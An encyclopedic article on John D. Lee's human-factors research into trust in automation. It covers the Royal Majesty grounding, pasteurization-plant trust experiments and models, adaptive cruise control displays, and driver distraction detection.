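# John D. Lee on trust in automation and appropriate reliance on AI

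## John D. Lee and the theory of appropriate trust

John D. Lee is an industrial engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who studies when people hand a task over to a machine, and when they should. His field is human factors, the study of how people work with technology and how designers can fit technology to them. He defines automation as any technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes, including autopilots, factory controllers and search tools. His best-known work is *Trust in automation* (2004), a review he wrote with Katrina See while both were at the University of Iowa. They argued that people often rely on automation that can't do the job well and often refuse to use capable automation, and that trust explains much of both mistakes. On this view, designers should try to match people's trust to what a machine can do, which will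 sometimes mean lowering that trust.

Lee received his doctorate from the University of Illinois, where the psychologist Neville Moray chaired his committee. His dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reported four experiments on people running a simulated pasteurization plant. He then spent six years in industry, and he told STTG, a technical group for human factors researchers, that he did not at first intend to become a professor. He later went to Iowa, and *Industrial engineering professor provides national expertise on the driver distraction threat* (Knisely, 2009) reported his move to Wisconsin that June. His University of Wisconsin-Madison profile, *John Lee*, lists *Designing for People*, a widely used textbook he wrote with Christopher Wickens, Yili Liu and Linda Boyle, and *The Oxford Handbook of Cognitive Engineering*, which he edited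 with Alex Kirlik. He and Erin Chiou have since argued that matching trust to capability is too narrow a goal.

### A ship off course and a mill that would not automate

Before the review, Lee worked on ship navigation for the US Coast Guard. Lee and Sanquist (2000), in *Augmenting the Operator Function Model with Cognitive Operations*, split the navigator's job into functions such as keeping to a track and avoiding collisions, listed the mental tasks each function requires, and compared the lists with and without new equipment. Some advanced radars, for instance, draw a "safety zone" around each nearby ship. The radar calculates the zone from current speed and heading but leaves out the international rules on which way a ship must turn. Instructors at a training simulator had seen that mariners with these radars, when on a collision course near land, tended to turn left, where the display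 showed room. The other ship obeyed the rules and turned right, which put the two back on a collision course. Mariners with ordinary radar seldom made that mistake. The mariners with advanced radar treated the display as if it covered the whole situation, though the evidence for this is instructors' experience rather than a controlled trial.

Electronic charts posed a subtler problem because they could hide the loss of a satellite signal. A navigator with a paper chart takes bearings on landmarks, plots the ship's position, and compares it with the position expected from the ship's speed and heading. If the two disagree, something is wrong. An electronic chart plots the satellite position automatically, and if the signal fails, it can switch to dead reckoning, which extrapolates the position from speed and heading. A mariner who misses the brief alarm then sees the ship displayed exactly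 on course, even if it has drifted.

The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground in just this way on 10 June 1995, about 10 miles east of Nantucket, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the error to an antenna cable that worked loose within about an hour of departure (*Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty*, 1997). The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, chirped for one second, and then showed the abbreviations SOL and DR on its small display. The autopilot steered by a position that no longer allowed for wind and current, and by the end the ship was 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Lee and See write that the ship drifted for 24 hours. The NTSB says more than 34, but the times in its account (about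 12:52 one day and 22:25 the next) are about 33.5 hours apart.

The officers plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but they used coordinates from the same GPS. They also relied on an alarm that sounded if the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead reckoning differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS was also dead reckoning from the same compass and speed readings, the two positions were bound to agree and the alarm stayed silent. A separate radio system, Loran-C, showed the correct position at the grounding site, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned on the voyage. Lookouts reported red lights that should not have been there, and then blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing. He had already told the master that he had seen a buoy when he had not. He testified that he did so because he had "checked the GPS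 and was on track". The GPS had been reliable for three and a half years, and the NTSB concluded that the officers may have stopped thinking they needed a second source of position.

Lee and See contrast this with the paper mills that Shoshana Zuboff described in 1988, where some operators rejected automatic controllers and the mills lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

Parasuraman and Riley named these two failures in 1997, calling overreliance on automation *misuse* and its neglect or underuse *disuse*. They wrote that false alarms are a common cause of disuse. When the condition an alarm detects is rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms, and people start to ignore it. Lee and See adopted both terms and wrote that people misuse automation when they unknowingly violate the assumptions under which it works but still rely on it. Reliance here means letting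 the automation do the task. Lee and See treat it as an on-or-off choice for simplicity, but they acknowledge that in practice it comes in degrees.

Parasuraman and Riley used another term, *abuse*, for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who operate it. They argued that abuse leads to misuse and disuse. The concept is also relevant to the Royal Majesty. The NTSB's finding of probable cause begins with the officers' overreliance, but it also names the cruise line's failure to train them, deficiencies in the design of the bridge system and the procedures for using it, and the second officer's failure to act on what he saw. The GPS unit had a switch for an external alarm, but nobody had connected one. A theory of the operator's trust explains only some of these failures.

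### Trust as an attitude

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine.

Lee and See define trust as an attitude. They borrow a chain from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Suppose a plant operator believes that an automatic controller held the temperature steady all week. She feels confident that it will do so today, and that feeling is trust. She intends to leave the temperature to the controller, but she may not do so if setting it up would take more time than she has.

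Other researchers had put trust elsewhere on the chain, some calling it an expectation and others a state of vulnerability that a person enters by acting. The definition that Lee and See call the most widely accepted, from Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman in 1995, makes it an intention, the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". Lee and See object that workload, confidence in one's own skill and the effort of switching a system on also affect what people intend and do, so a researcher who defines trust as an intention or an act cannot separate its effect from theirs. An overloaded operator who never engages the controller would count as distrusting it, and an exhausted one who leaves it running would count as trusting it, whatever either of them thought.

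Both definitions are still in use, so studies of "trust" can measure different things. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, tried to combine them. They rename Lee and See's attitude "perceived trustworthiness" and keep "trust" for the intention, a yes-or-no decision that a person reaches by weighing perceived trustworthiness against perceived risk. By perceived risk they mean whatever the person expects to gain or lose without the machine's help. Someone can honestly say that he trusts his navigation system and still take his usual road to work because he thinks that road is better.

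They also object that Lee and See's account of appropriate trust compares trust only with the machine's capability. Suppose a driver has left plenty of time and the motorway will probably get him to work slightly early. His outdated navigation system proposes local roads, which might be quicker or might make him late. Staying on the motorway is the better choice. But even if he judges the navigation system with perfect accuracy, he may follow it because he underrates his own sense of the traffic or weighs risks in an unusual way.

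The complaint is valid but limited, and Lee and See's theory can accommodate most of it. They say that trust combines with self-confidence, perceived risk and workload before a person forms an intention. However, one of their diagrams labels matched trust as "leading to appropriate use", which is true only if the person also judges the alternative fairly. Wisniewski and colleagues offer a way to classify concepts but report no experiment, so it is still unclear which vocabulary predicts behaviour better.

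### Calibration, resolution and specificity

That diagram plots trust against capability, with a diagonal line where the two match. Trust above the line is overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and trust below it is distrust, which can lead to disuse. *Calibration* is how closely a person's trust matches the automation's capability. *Resolution* is how precisely differences in trust reflect differences in capability, and it is poor when a wide range of capability produces only a narrow range of trust.

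A hypothetical example shows why a designer needs both calibration and resolution. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time on task A and 60% of the time on task B, the two tasks come up equally often, and its user expects it to be right 75% of the time on each. Her trust is perfectly calibrated on average, because the system is right 75% of the time overall. But her trust has no resolution, because it is the same for both tasks despite the 30-point difference in capability. She trusts the system 15 points too little on A and 15 points too much on B, and these errors cancel out in the average.

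Suppose she knows she would be right 70% of the time on either task working by hand. She expects 75% from the machine, so she gives it everything, and together they get 75% right. If she could tell the tasks apart, she would give it A and keep B, and they would get 80%. A general warning that the system is "less reliable than you think" would not help. If it lowered her expectation to 65% on both tasks, she would do everything herself and get 70%.

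The arithmetic works because the example expresses trust as an expected percentage, which can be compared directly with accuracy. Most studies ask people to rate their trust on a scale, and Lee and See's diagram includes no rule for converting a rating of seven out of ten into a success rate. With such ratings, researchers can more easily show that trust rises and falls with capability than that the level of trust matches the level of capability.

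*Specificity* concerns what trust attaches to. With high functional specificity, a person trusts or distrusts a particular function or mode, and with low functional specificity, the system as a whole. The user above may lack resolution because she has one opinion of the whole machine. With high temporal specificity, trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment or situation to situation, and with low temporal specificity, it follows only long-run changes. The officers of the Royal Majesty had a fair estimate of how the GPS had performed over three and a half years, but they did not adjust that estimate for how it was performing that afternoon.

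A trusting temperament does not always make people worse at monitoring automation. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Indramani Singh, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while those who scored low caught 18.7%. One would expect the reverse from the scale's name. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, as some studies of trust between people also indicate, but they offer this as a possibility for others to test.

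### What trust rests on

People need information to match their trust to what automation can do. Lee and See sort this information into three kinds, which Lee and Moray first distinguished in 1992. *Performance* is what the automation does now and has done in the past. *Process* is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is why it was built and whether people are using it as its designers intended. Lee and See found that the terms of more than a dozen earlier accounts of trust, most of them about trust between people, fit under these headings. The Royal Majesty column below applies the scheme to the NTSB's findings.

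| Basis | Counterpart between people | On the Royal Majesty |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Ability | Three and a half years of accurate positions |
| Process | Integrity | The GPS fell back on dead reckoning, and the alarm compared two estimates with the same inputs |
| Purpose | Benevolence | The maker designed the GPS in the 1980s as a stand-alone device; on this ship it fed an autopilot |

The officers had the information in the first row of the table and apparently little of that in the other two. The autopilot's manufacturer also lacked some of this information. It told the NTSB that nobody had informed it, while the ship was under construction, that the GPS would default to dead reckoning.

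Trust that rests on a single basis tends to be fragile, according to research on relationships between people that Lee and See draw on. If someone trusts a system only because of its good results, a bad result removes their only reason to trust it. Someone who also knows how the system works can see that the failure came from, say, a blocked sensor, and keep trusting it when the sensor is clear. Inconsistency between the bases also damages trust. For example, managers whose actions contradict their declared intentions quickly lose people's trust. Trust built on performance alone can also persist when it shouldn't, as it did on the Royal Majesty. The failure never showed up as bad performance on the screen, and only knowledge of the process would have given the officers a reason to look further.

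The bases of trust can develop in different orders. In one well-known study, couples came to trust each other first from predictable behaviour, then from dependability, and finally from faith. Bonnie Muir expected trust in machines to grow in the same order, but when she and Moray ran the experiment, faith mattered early and predictability late. Lee and See's explanation is that people use whatever information they have. A new operator, for example, has read what the machine is for but has not yet seen it run.

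Purpose is also where the comparison with human trust is weakest. A machine has no goodwill, so Lee and See count its designers' intentions instead. A machine also doesn't form an opinion of its user. In a 2000 study by Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues, participants could delegate control of a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator but was actually the same controller. Their decision to delegate depended partly on how trustworthy they thought they themselves appeared, but only when they believed they were delegating to a person.

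### How people take the information in

People can have the right information and still trust automation too much or too little, because they seldom calculate how much trust it deserves. Lee and See describe three routes to trust. On the analytic route, people use evidence to estimate how likely the automation is to succeed and how bad a failure would be. On the analogical route, they place it in a familiar category or rely on rules, reputation and gossip. James Bliss and colleagues found in 1995 that false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, and that a rumour that false alarms were rarer than they really were counteracted this effect. On the affective route, trust depends on feeling. One of Zuboff's operators used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire, and felt uneasy when working through a computer meant losing both.

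Lee and See think feelings influence analysis more than analysis corrects feelings. Part of their evidence comes from a gambling task in which healthy people began to sweat slightly before risky choices, and to avoid them, before they could say which choices were risky. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex kept making choices that lost money in the long run. Those experiments support the role of emotion in decisions generally, but they involved money and cards, so they are only indirect evidence about trust in machines. Studies of displays are more directly relevant. Michelle Yeh and Christopher Wickens found in 2001 that a more realistic image made people trust and rely more on a system that pointed out targets, and in another study pilots followed an aid's advice more blindly when it came with detailed pictures. The officers on the Royal Majesty likewise had a detailed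 map that showed their ship on its track.

### Designing for appropriate trust

Lee and See first advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. Much of their other advice follows from the bases of trust. A designer should show how the automation has performed in different situations, since an overall success rate wouldn't help the user in the example above tell task A from task B. The display should show intermediate results in a form operators can follow, so that they can spot a mistake before the final answer appears. Operators should also learn what the system was built for and how reliable to expect it to be. When there is no time for a person to weigh a decision, however, Lee and See would give the automation final authority.

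Lee and See are wary of human-like features. In the studies they review, formal photographs, consistent voices and tidy layouts all raise trust, though none of these necessarily reflects how well the system works. A machine that talks like a colleague may lead people to expect a colleague's abilities. Lee and See do not rule such features out, and even suggest that a designer might vary how synthetic a voice sounds to signal reliability, but they want designers to test whether people's trust matches what the system can do.

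The hardest choice they leave to designers is between *trustworthy* automation, which performs efficiently and reliably, and *trustable* automation, which people can judge well enough to rely on at the right times. The best performance sometimes requires algorithms that operators can't understand. In the invented example, the opaque system was right 90% of the time on A and 60% on B, and the user, who couldn't tell where it was weak, relied on it for both and got 75% overall. A simpler system might be right only 86% of the time on A and 56% on B, but make clear which task it does badly. The user would then give it A and do B herself at 70%, for a combined 78%. The simpler system would still produce a better overall result as long as its accuracy on A stayed above 80%.

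Different figures can easily favor the opaque machine. If the user were right only half the time by hand, she would do best to give both tasks to whichever machine she had, and the opaque one would perform better. Lee and See therefore say only that a simpler and less capable system may be preferable in some circumstances. They call their design guidance tentative and leave open how far better displays and training could remove the need to choose between simplicity and capability.

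## How trust and reliance change with experience

Some of the evidence for Lee and See's theory comes from experiments in which people ran a pasteurization plant in a *microworld*, a simplified simulation of a real system used for controlled research. The plant had two pumps and a heater, and the operator could set each to manual or automatic control. Managing a system this way, instead of operating it continuously, is called *supervisory control*. Lee and Moray asked participants about their trust after every trial, rather than only once at the end as most studies do, so they could see how trust changed when something broke.

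### The pasteurization plant

In the experiment that Lee and Moray published in 1992, each participant completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that a pump stopped responding accurately at trials 26 and 40. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) adds that the pump failed for a single trial on one day and for every trial on another. Participants rated their trust on a ten-point scale. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply when it failed. Lee found that the effects of both brief and continuing faults spread over several trials. A fault in one controller did not lower trust in the others, so participants judged the parts of the plant separately.

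Lee and Moray's 1994 paper added *self-confidence*, a person's confidence in doing the task by hand. People generally used an automatic controller when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and they seldom split a trial between automatic and manual control. A time-series model based on trust, self-confidence and each person's individual bias explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much people used the controllers. Those percentages do not measure the effect of trust alone, because the model also included each person's previous use of the automation, and people often keep using a controller from one trial to the next out of habit. The individual biases seem to reflect something real, since Lee found in a further experiment that they corresponded to people's general attitudes towards automation.

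Operators also monitored a controller more often when they distrusted it. This is a sensible use of attention, but it means that people check trusted automation less often, as happened with the GPS on the Royal Majesty.

### The trust equation

Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give the equation that Lee and Moray fitted to their 1992 data. With its coefficients multiplied out, it is:

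Trust now = 0.570 × previous trust − 0.740 × current fault + 0.296 × previous fault + 0.062 × current performance − 0.013 × previous performance

"Previous" means one trial earlier. Trust runs from 1 to 10, and performance is the plant's output as a percentage of the best possible. The fault term is a code from 1 to 4, for average errors of 15%, 20%, 30% and 35% in what the pump delivered. Dekarske and colleagues also show a random term for variation that the other terms don't explain.

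Because of the first term, 57% of a change in trust remains on the next trial, 32% on the one after and 19% on the third, if nothing else happens. The terms for previous faults and performance have the opposite signs to the current ones, so they cancel part of what carries over. If the largest fault occurs for one trial and output holds steady, trust falls by 2.96 points. It is only 0.50 points below its old level on the next trial and 0.29 below on the one after. If the fault continues instead, trust is down by 2.96 points on the first trial, 3.46 on the second and 3.75 on the third, and it levels off about 4.1 points below its old level. In practice output would drop as well, and trust would fall further.

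Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding older trials did not improve the fit. Older events still matter, but only through their lasting effect on trust.

With no faults and output at 100%, the equation settles at 11.4 on a scale that stops at 10. The ratings behind it may also exaggerate the link between trust and performance. Dekarske and colleagues point out that the instructions told participants they would be assessing "the plant's performance", with trust as one of four criteria, which may have led them to rate the plant's results.

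### When distrust sustains itself

The equation takes performance as given, but an operator's choices partly determine what performance she sees. Lee and See therefore describe trust as part of a closed loop, in which trust affects reliance, reliance affects what a person observes, and those observations affect trust. If an operator switches off a faulty controller and someone later repairs it, she may never see it working again, so distrust that was accurate at first can last after the repair.

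Whether people can judge automation without relying on it depends on the machine. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, compare a radar with a photocopier's automatic sorter. An air traffic controller can see how well the radar is working even when she does not accept its information, but people can judge the sorter only by using it.

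Gao and Lee's model builds on decision field theory, in which a preference between two options builds up over time until it crosses a threshold. They extended the theory from single decisions to a series in which each choice affects the information available for the next. The model also follows the progression from beliefs to behaviour that Lee and See had borrowed from Ajzen and Fishbein.

The operator begins with a *belief* about the automation's capability. While she can observe the automation, her belief moves towards its true capability:

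Belief(n) = Belief(n−1) + [Capability(n−1) − Belief(n−1)] ÷ b₁

Here n counts the steps, and b₁ is 1 if the display conveys the automation's capability perfectly and larger if the display is less informative. While she cannot observe the automation, her belief drifts back towards its initial value at a rate set by another number, b₀.

*Trust* then follows belief with a delay:

Trust(n) = (1 − s) × Trust(n−1) + s × Belief(n) + noise

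A small s means strong inertia. Self-confidence follows the same rule, with the operator's belief about her own skill in place of her belief about the machine. Her *preference* for automatic control is the difference between the two:

Preference(n) = Trust(n) − Self-confidence(n)

The operator switches to automatic control when her preference for it rises above a threshold, θ, and to manual control when it falls below −θ. Between those values, she stays in her current mode.

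A noise-free example shows the trap. It uses Gao and Lee's values of 0.5 for s and 0.27 for θ, and assumes a perfect display. The operator's self-confidence stays at 0.6 and her trust starts at 0.9. She will switch to manual control if her trust drops below 0.33, and back to automatic if it rises above 0.87. The automation's capability falls to 0.2, and someone repairs the automation just after she switches to manual control.

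| Step | True capability | Trust if she can always observe the automation | Control | Trust if she can observe it only in use | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 | 0.90 | Automatic | 0.90 | Automatic |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.55 | Automatic | 0.55 | Automatic |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.375 | Automatic | 0.375 | Automatic |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.29 | Manual | 0.29 | Manual |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.59 | Manual | 0.24 | Manual |
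| 5 | 0.9 | 0.75 | Manual | 0.22 | Manual |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.82 | Manual | 0.21 | Manual |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.86 | Manual | 0.21 | Manual |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.88 | Automatic | 0.20 | Manual |

She returns to the automation on the fifth step after the repair if she can always observe it. If she can observe it only while using it, and her last belief persists, her trust keeps falling towards 0.2 while the repaired machine goes unused.

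Gao and Lee's full model allows that last belief to fade. They found that a b₀ of 50 fitted their data slightly better than very low or very high values. With that value and an initial belief of 0.9, the operator in the example would go back to automatic control after about 157 steps. But this would happen because her memory of the fault had faded, so she would go back just as soon if nobody had repaired it.

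The threshold can make the operator rely too little on the automation even when she can see everything. If the repair restored capability only to 0.85, her trust would settle at 0.85, short of the 0.87 she needs, and she would keep working by hand at 0.6 even though her trust was perfectly calibrated. In practice, random variation would probably push her over the threshold eventually.

In the model, the display also strongly affects how soon an operator abandons faulty automation. In fitting the model, Gao and Lee set b₁ at 2 for operators who heard sounds linked to the state of the plant and at 10 for those who heard meaningless noise. With those values, the operator in the example abandons the faulty automation on the 5th step with the useful sounds and on the 18th with the noise.

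### How well the model fits

The data came from an experiment by See in which 24 people ran a newer version of the plant for 38 four-minute trials. Faults affected automatic control in some trials and manual control in others, and grew larger as the trials went on. Gao and Lee simulated 100 operators and used 28 of the trials to compare how much time the real and simulated operators spent in automatic control. The model explained 74% to 79% of the variance across the four conditions.

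The fit is good, but Gao and Lee chose some parameter values by searching for ones that fitted well. They also varied the parameters one at a time for a single condition, in which the model explained 79%. Setting the threshold to zero cut this to 6%, because the simulated operators switched back and forth within trials, which real people rarely did. Removing the inertia in trust cut it only to 77%, and assuming a perfect display raised it to 80%. The reliance data therefore support a threshold much more strongly than they support inertia in trust.

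The trust ratings are better evidence for that part of the model. The correlation between simulated and reported trust ranged from 0.73 to 0.90. For self-confidence, the correlation was above 0.8 in all but one condition. It was 0.47 in that condition, largely because one participant's self-confidence collapsed when the faults began.

See's experiment did not test the trap. Every trial began in automatic control, so participants always had a chance to see how the automation was doing, and Gao and Lee modelled it as always observable. Their evidence on automation that people can observe only while using it comes entirely from simulation. They suggest that this difference may help explain why trust in Lee and Moray's pump did not fully recover when the pump improved, while people in two other studies went back to recovered automation without delay. This is plausible, but confirming it would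 take an experiment that varies only what people can observe. Gao and Lee also acknowledge that representing capability as a single number is too simple for many systems.

Gao, Lee and Zhang later extended the model to supply chains, where several operators each manage their own automation. There, one operator's reliance on automation affects whether the others cooperate, and their cooperation affects that operator's reliance.

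### Replications and rival models

In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Jieun Lee (not John D. Lee), Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated Muir and Moray's plant experiment with undergraduates but did not replicate the finding that faith matters early and predictability late. The project's earlier abstract, *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, had predicted the same order, but dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. Unlike the original participants, the new ones used automatic control more than manual control. Since people learn about automation by using it, the two groups may have based their trust on quite different evidence. The result casts doubt on any fixed order in which trust develops, but it doesn't affect the trust equation, which treats trust as a single quantity.

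Professionals may also judge automation differently from students. British railway signallers supervise a system that sets routes for trains from the timetable but does not show which route it will set next. Researchers watched experienced signallers at four signalling centres for 90 minutes and asked them about their trust. Understanding of the automation was the strongest factor in the signallers' trust, whereas reliability and competence usually matter most in laboratory studies. The reason may be that a safety-critical system has to be highly reliable before anyone installs it. The signallers rarely switched the system off. When they doubted it, they set a route before it could, or disabled it on one section of track. Because they could overrule the automation in one place and keep watching it in others, distrust had less chance to sustain itself than if they could only switch off the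 whole system.

Gao and Lee's model updates trust and self-confidence separately, but an experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that the two are more closely linked. They gave 75 people a memory test. On each of 40 trials, participants picked the picture they thought they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid, made a final choice and rated their trust in the aid. The aid's failures changed trust more than its successes did. The size of the change also depended on the person's own performance. A correct recommendation raised trust more when the person's first answer had been wrong, and an incorrect one lowered trust more when the final answer was wrong.

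Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, propose a direct alternative to Lee and Moray's equation. Each success by the machine adds a fixed weight to one running total, and each failure adds a weight to a second. Predicted trust is the first total divided by the sum of both. As the totals grow, each new event changes trust less, so trust levels off. In one illustration, where a success has a weight of 20 and a failure has a weight of 50, trust settles at 0.78 for a machine that is right 90% of the time and at 0.48 for one that is right 70% of the time. Someone who weights failures more heavily than successes would therefore keep undertrusting the machine however long they used it.

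Guo and Yang tested their model on 39 people who worked with four simulated surveillance drones for 100 trials. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's model that Guo and Yang had adapted to use only the drones' record of success and failure. Most participants' trust followed the expected pattern, but some people's fluctuated widely and four almost always reported very low trust. The model assumes that the machine's reliability never changes. After a long run of successes, a new fault barely changes its prediction, whereas Lee and Moray were studying what happens when a machine that has been working well breaks down. Guo and Yang's model is the better choice for a stable machine, but this test does not show which model is better for one that fails and recovers.

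A recent experiment on AI assistants supports the basic idea that people compare their trust in automation with their self-confidence when deciding whether to rely on it. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The assistant was right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time respectively. On each trial, participants either answered themselves or delegated to the assistant. They estimate that a 10-point increase in belief in the assistant's accuracy raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, and a 10-point increase in self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. Biswas and colleagues call belief the stronger influence, but the margins of error are wide enough that the two could have equal weight, as they do in Gao and Lee's model.

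Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction after each answer, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, would require. They also carried beliefs from one task to the next. If someone ended one task believing the assistant to be 10 points more accurate, they began the next about 3 points more optimistic, although the tasks had little in common. In Lee and Moray's plant, distrust of one controller did not spread to the others. The plant had separate controllers for separate machines, while the assistant did all three jobs under one name, and people may find it harder to judge a single assistant's functions separately. Participants saw both the assistant's answer and the correct one after every trial, even if they had not delegated, so they could still discover that an assistant they had stopped using was worth using. Many users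 of real assistants don't find out how well the assistant would have answered the questions they never ask it.

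## Drivers, attention and automated vehicles

Adaptive cruise control gives drivers much the same choice as the pasteurization plant's operators had. It holds a set speed on an open road and slows the car to keep a set gap behind a slower vehicle, and drivers can use it or control their speed themselves. But drivers have to watch the road as well as the automation, and they can crash within seconds if they take over too late.

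### Showing the limits of cruise control

In *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, Seppelt and Lee (2006) tested a simulated system with limits copied from a 2004 Mercedes-Benz. It could not brake harder than 0.28 g, about a third of the car's braking power. In the most severe test, the car ahead braked at 0.75 g for one second. The cruise control would need about 2.7 seconds to lose the same speed, and the gap would shrink as it did so. Heavy rain could also stop the radar from detecting the car ahead. The cruise control then accelerated towards 55 mph, as it would on an empty road.

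Many drivers don't know about such limits. Seppelt and Lee cite a 1995 study in which drivers failed to brake for a stationary queue because they believed the cruise control would handle it. In a study for the US road safety agency, NHTSA, only two of the participating early adopters knew that their own cars' systems did not detect stopped vehicles. Even so, they made few critical errors and did not seem to grow complacent as their trust increased. Drivers who keep watching the road can evidently manage with a mistaken idea of the system, at least for a while.

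Designers often show information about automation only when it fails and needs attention. Seppelt and Lee instead put a small screen on the dashboard that always showed a yellow shape. Three quantities controlled the shape. In the example below, a car travels at 25 metres per second, 50 metres behind another travelling at 20.

| Quantity | Calculation | Example | Effect on the shape |
|---|---|---|---|
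| Time headway | Distance ÷ own speed | 2 seconds | Moves down as headway falls |
| Time to collision | Distance ÷ closing speed | 10 seconds | Grows taller as collision nears |
| Closing speed | Own speed − other car's speed | 5 metres per second | Grows wider as the car closes faster |

The shape was a triangle, like a yield sign, when the driver was gaining on the car ahead, and became a trapezoid when that car pulled away. Dashed lines marked the cruise control's braking limit, so the driver could see it approaching. The colour faded in rain, and the shape froze whenever the radar lost the car ahead.

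Half of the 24 drivers in the experiment had the display. Each driver made four 20-minute drives in a simulator, two by hand and two with cruise control available. On the drives with cruise control, either traffic or rain grew worse and then eased, causing up to 44 failures that each lasted between half a second and about five seconds. Drivers also answered spoken questions about restaurants, which measured their spare attention.

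In heavy traffic, drivers without the display took longer to brake as the failures became more severe. Drivers with the display braked about equally quickly whatever the severity, and they braked more often. All five collisions involved drivers without the display. That is a small number, and the statistical test treats the collisions as independent, although one driver may have had several.

While the cruise control was working, drivers used it about two-thirds of the time, with or without the display. Drivers with the display made 44% of their takeovers with a safe margin, compared with 36% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Seppelt and Lee also argue that the display led drivers to take over before the worst failures. Their evidence is a cluster of 11 takeovers, ten of them in traffic, and drivers with the display made eight of those ten. The faster braking is stronger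 evidence. The experiment did not measure trust, so it can't show whether the display worked by changing trust or just by making a shrinking gap easier to notice.

At the same level of failure, drivers used the cruise control less while conditions were improving than while they were getting worse. Their reliance lagged behind changes in the system's capability, as it had in the plant.

The display brought no clear benefit in the rain. Most drivers used the cruise control less when it rained, so they experienced few failures. Seppelt and Lee also concluded that the fading colour made it harder to notice when the shape froze. Yet even in the rain, drivers with the display answered the restaurant questions about 1.2 seconds sooner, with no loss of accuracy, which suggests that a continuous display does not necessarily overload people.

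The cruise control in Seppelt and Lee's experiment failed 44 times in 20 minutes, far more often than real cruise control does. They think the experiment may therefore understate the display's benefit, since people who rarely see failures rely on automation more heavily. It may also overstate the benefit, because drivers may stop looking at a display that has shown nothing unusual for months.

This first experiment compared the display with no display, so it could not show that informing drivers works better than warning them. *Keeping the driver in the loop* (Seppelt and Lee, 2019) compared these two approaches with 48 drivers in a simulator. Drivers who received continuous feedback relied on the cruise control more appropriately, responded to failures proactively more often and understood the system better than those who received only warnings. Combining pictures and sound worked best.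 Seppelt's doctoral thesis under Lee, *Supporting operator reliance on automation through continuous feedback* (2009), describes such a display as a way to convey purpose, process and performance together. The display therefore applies Lee and See's advice to reveal how automation works.

### Detecting a distracted driver

Lee also studied how a car might detect *cognitive distraction*, in which a driver's mind is on something else even if her eyes are on the road. For *Real-time detection of driver cognitive distraction using support vector machines* (2007), Liang, Reyes and Lee recorded ten people who each made six 15-minute drives in a simulator. On four of the drives, the driver listened at intervals to stock prices, kept track of two stocks and pressed a button to show whether each had risen or fallen.

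Dashboard cameras tracked the drivers' eyes. The researchers calculated ten measures of eye movement, including where and for how long drivers fixed their gaze, how their eyes followed moving objects and how often they blinked, and three measures of steering and lane position. They summarized these over windows of 5 to 40 seconds, so each window became a point in a space of up to 13 dimensions. They labelled each point "distracted" or "not distracted" and used a *support vector machine*, an algorithm that finds the boundary with the widest margin between two groups of points. The boundary can be curved, which helps when the measures matter in combination.

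They trained separate models for each driver, usually on 200 randomly chosen windows, and tested them on that driver's remaining windows. The models were right 81.1% of the time on average, compared with 72.7% for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The best version reached 96.1%. Models that used only the driving measures reached 54.4%, so most of the useful information came from the eye measures.

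Both headline figures probably overstate the method's performance. The 81.1% is an average over four definitions of distraction, two of which counted only the worst quarter of a driver's steering errors or reaction times. On those two, a model that labeled every case "not distracted" would be right at least 75% of the time. The support vector machines still seem to have a real advantage over logistic regression, because they also scored higher on sensitivity (1.54 to 1.37), a measure that corrects for such imbalances.

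The 96.1% result has a different problem, because that version used 40-second windows that each shared 38 seconds of data with the one before. The researchers picked training windows at random, so most test windows would have shared at least half their data with a training window. That version also labelled whole drives as distracted or not, so a model could score well by detecting any difference between the drives.

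*Algorithms to Assess Cognitive Distraction* (Lee, Reyes and colleagues, 2007), the project's final report, adds that models trained on some drivers gave variable and generally poor results on others. A car would therefore need to learn each driver's habits. It would also need to respond faster, since a system that summarizes 40 seconds of data may detect distraction only after the driver has missed a hazard.

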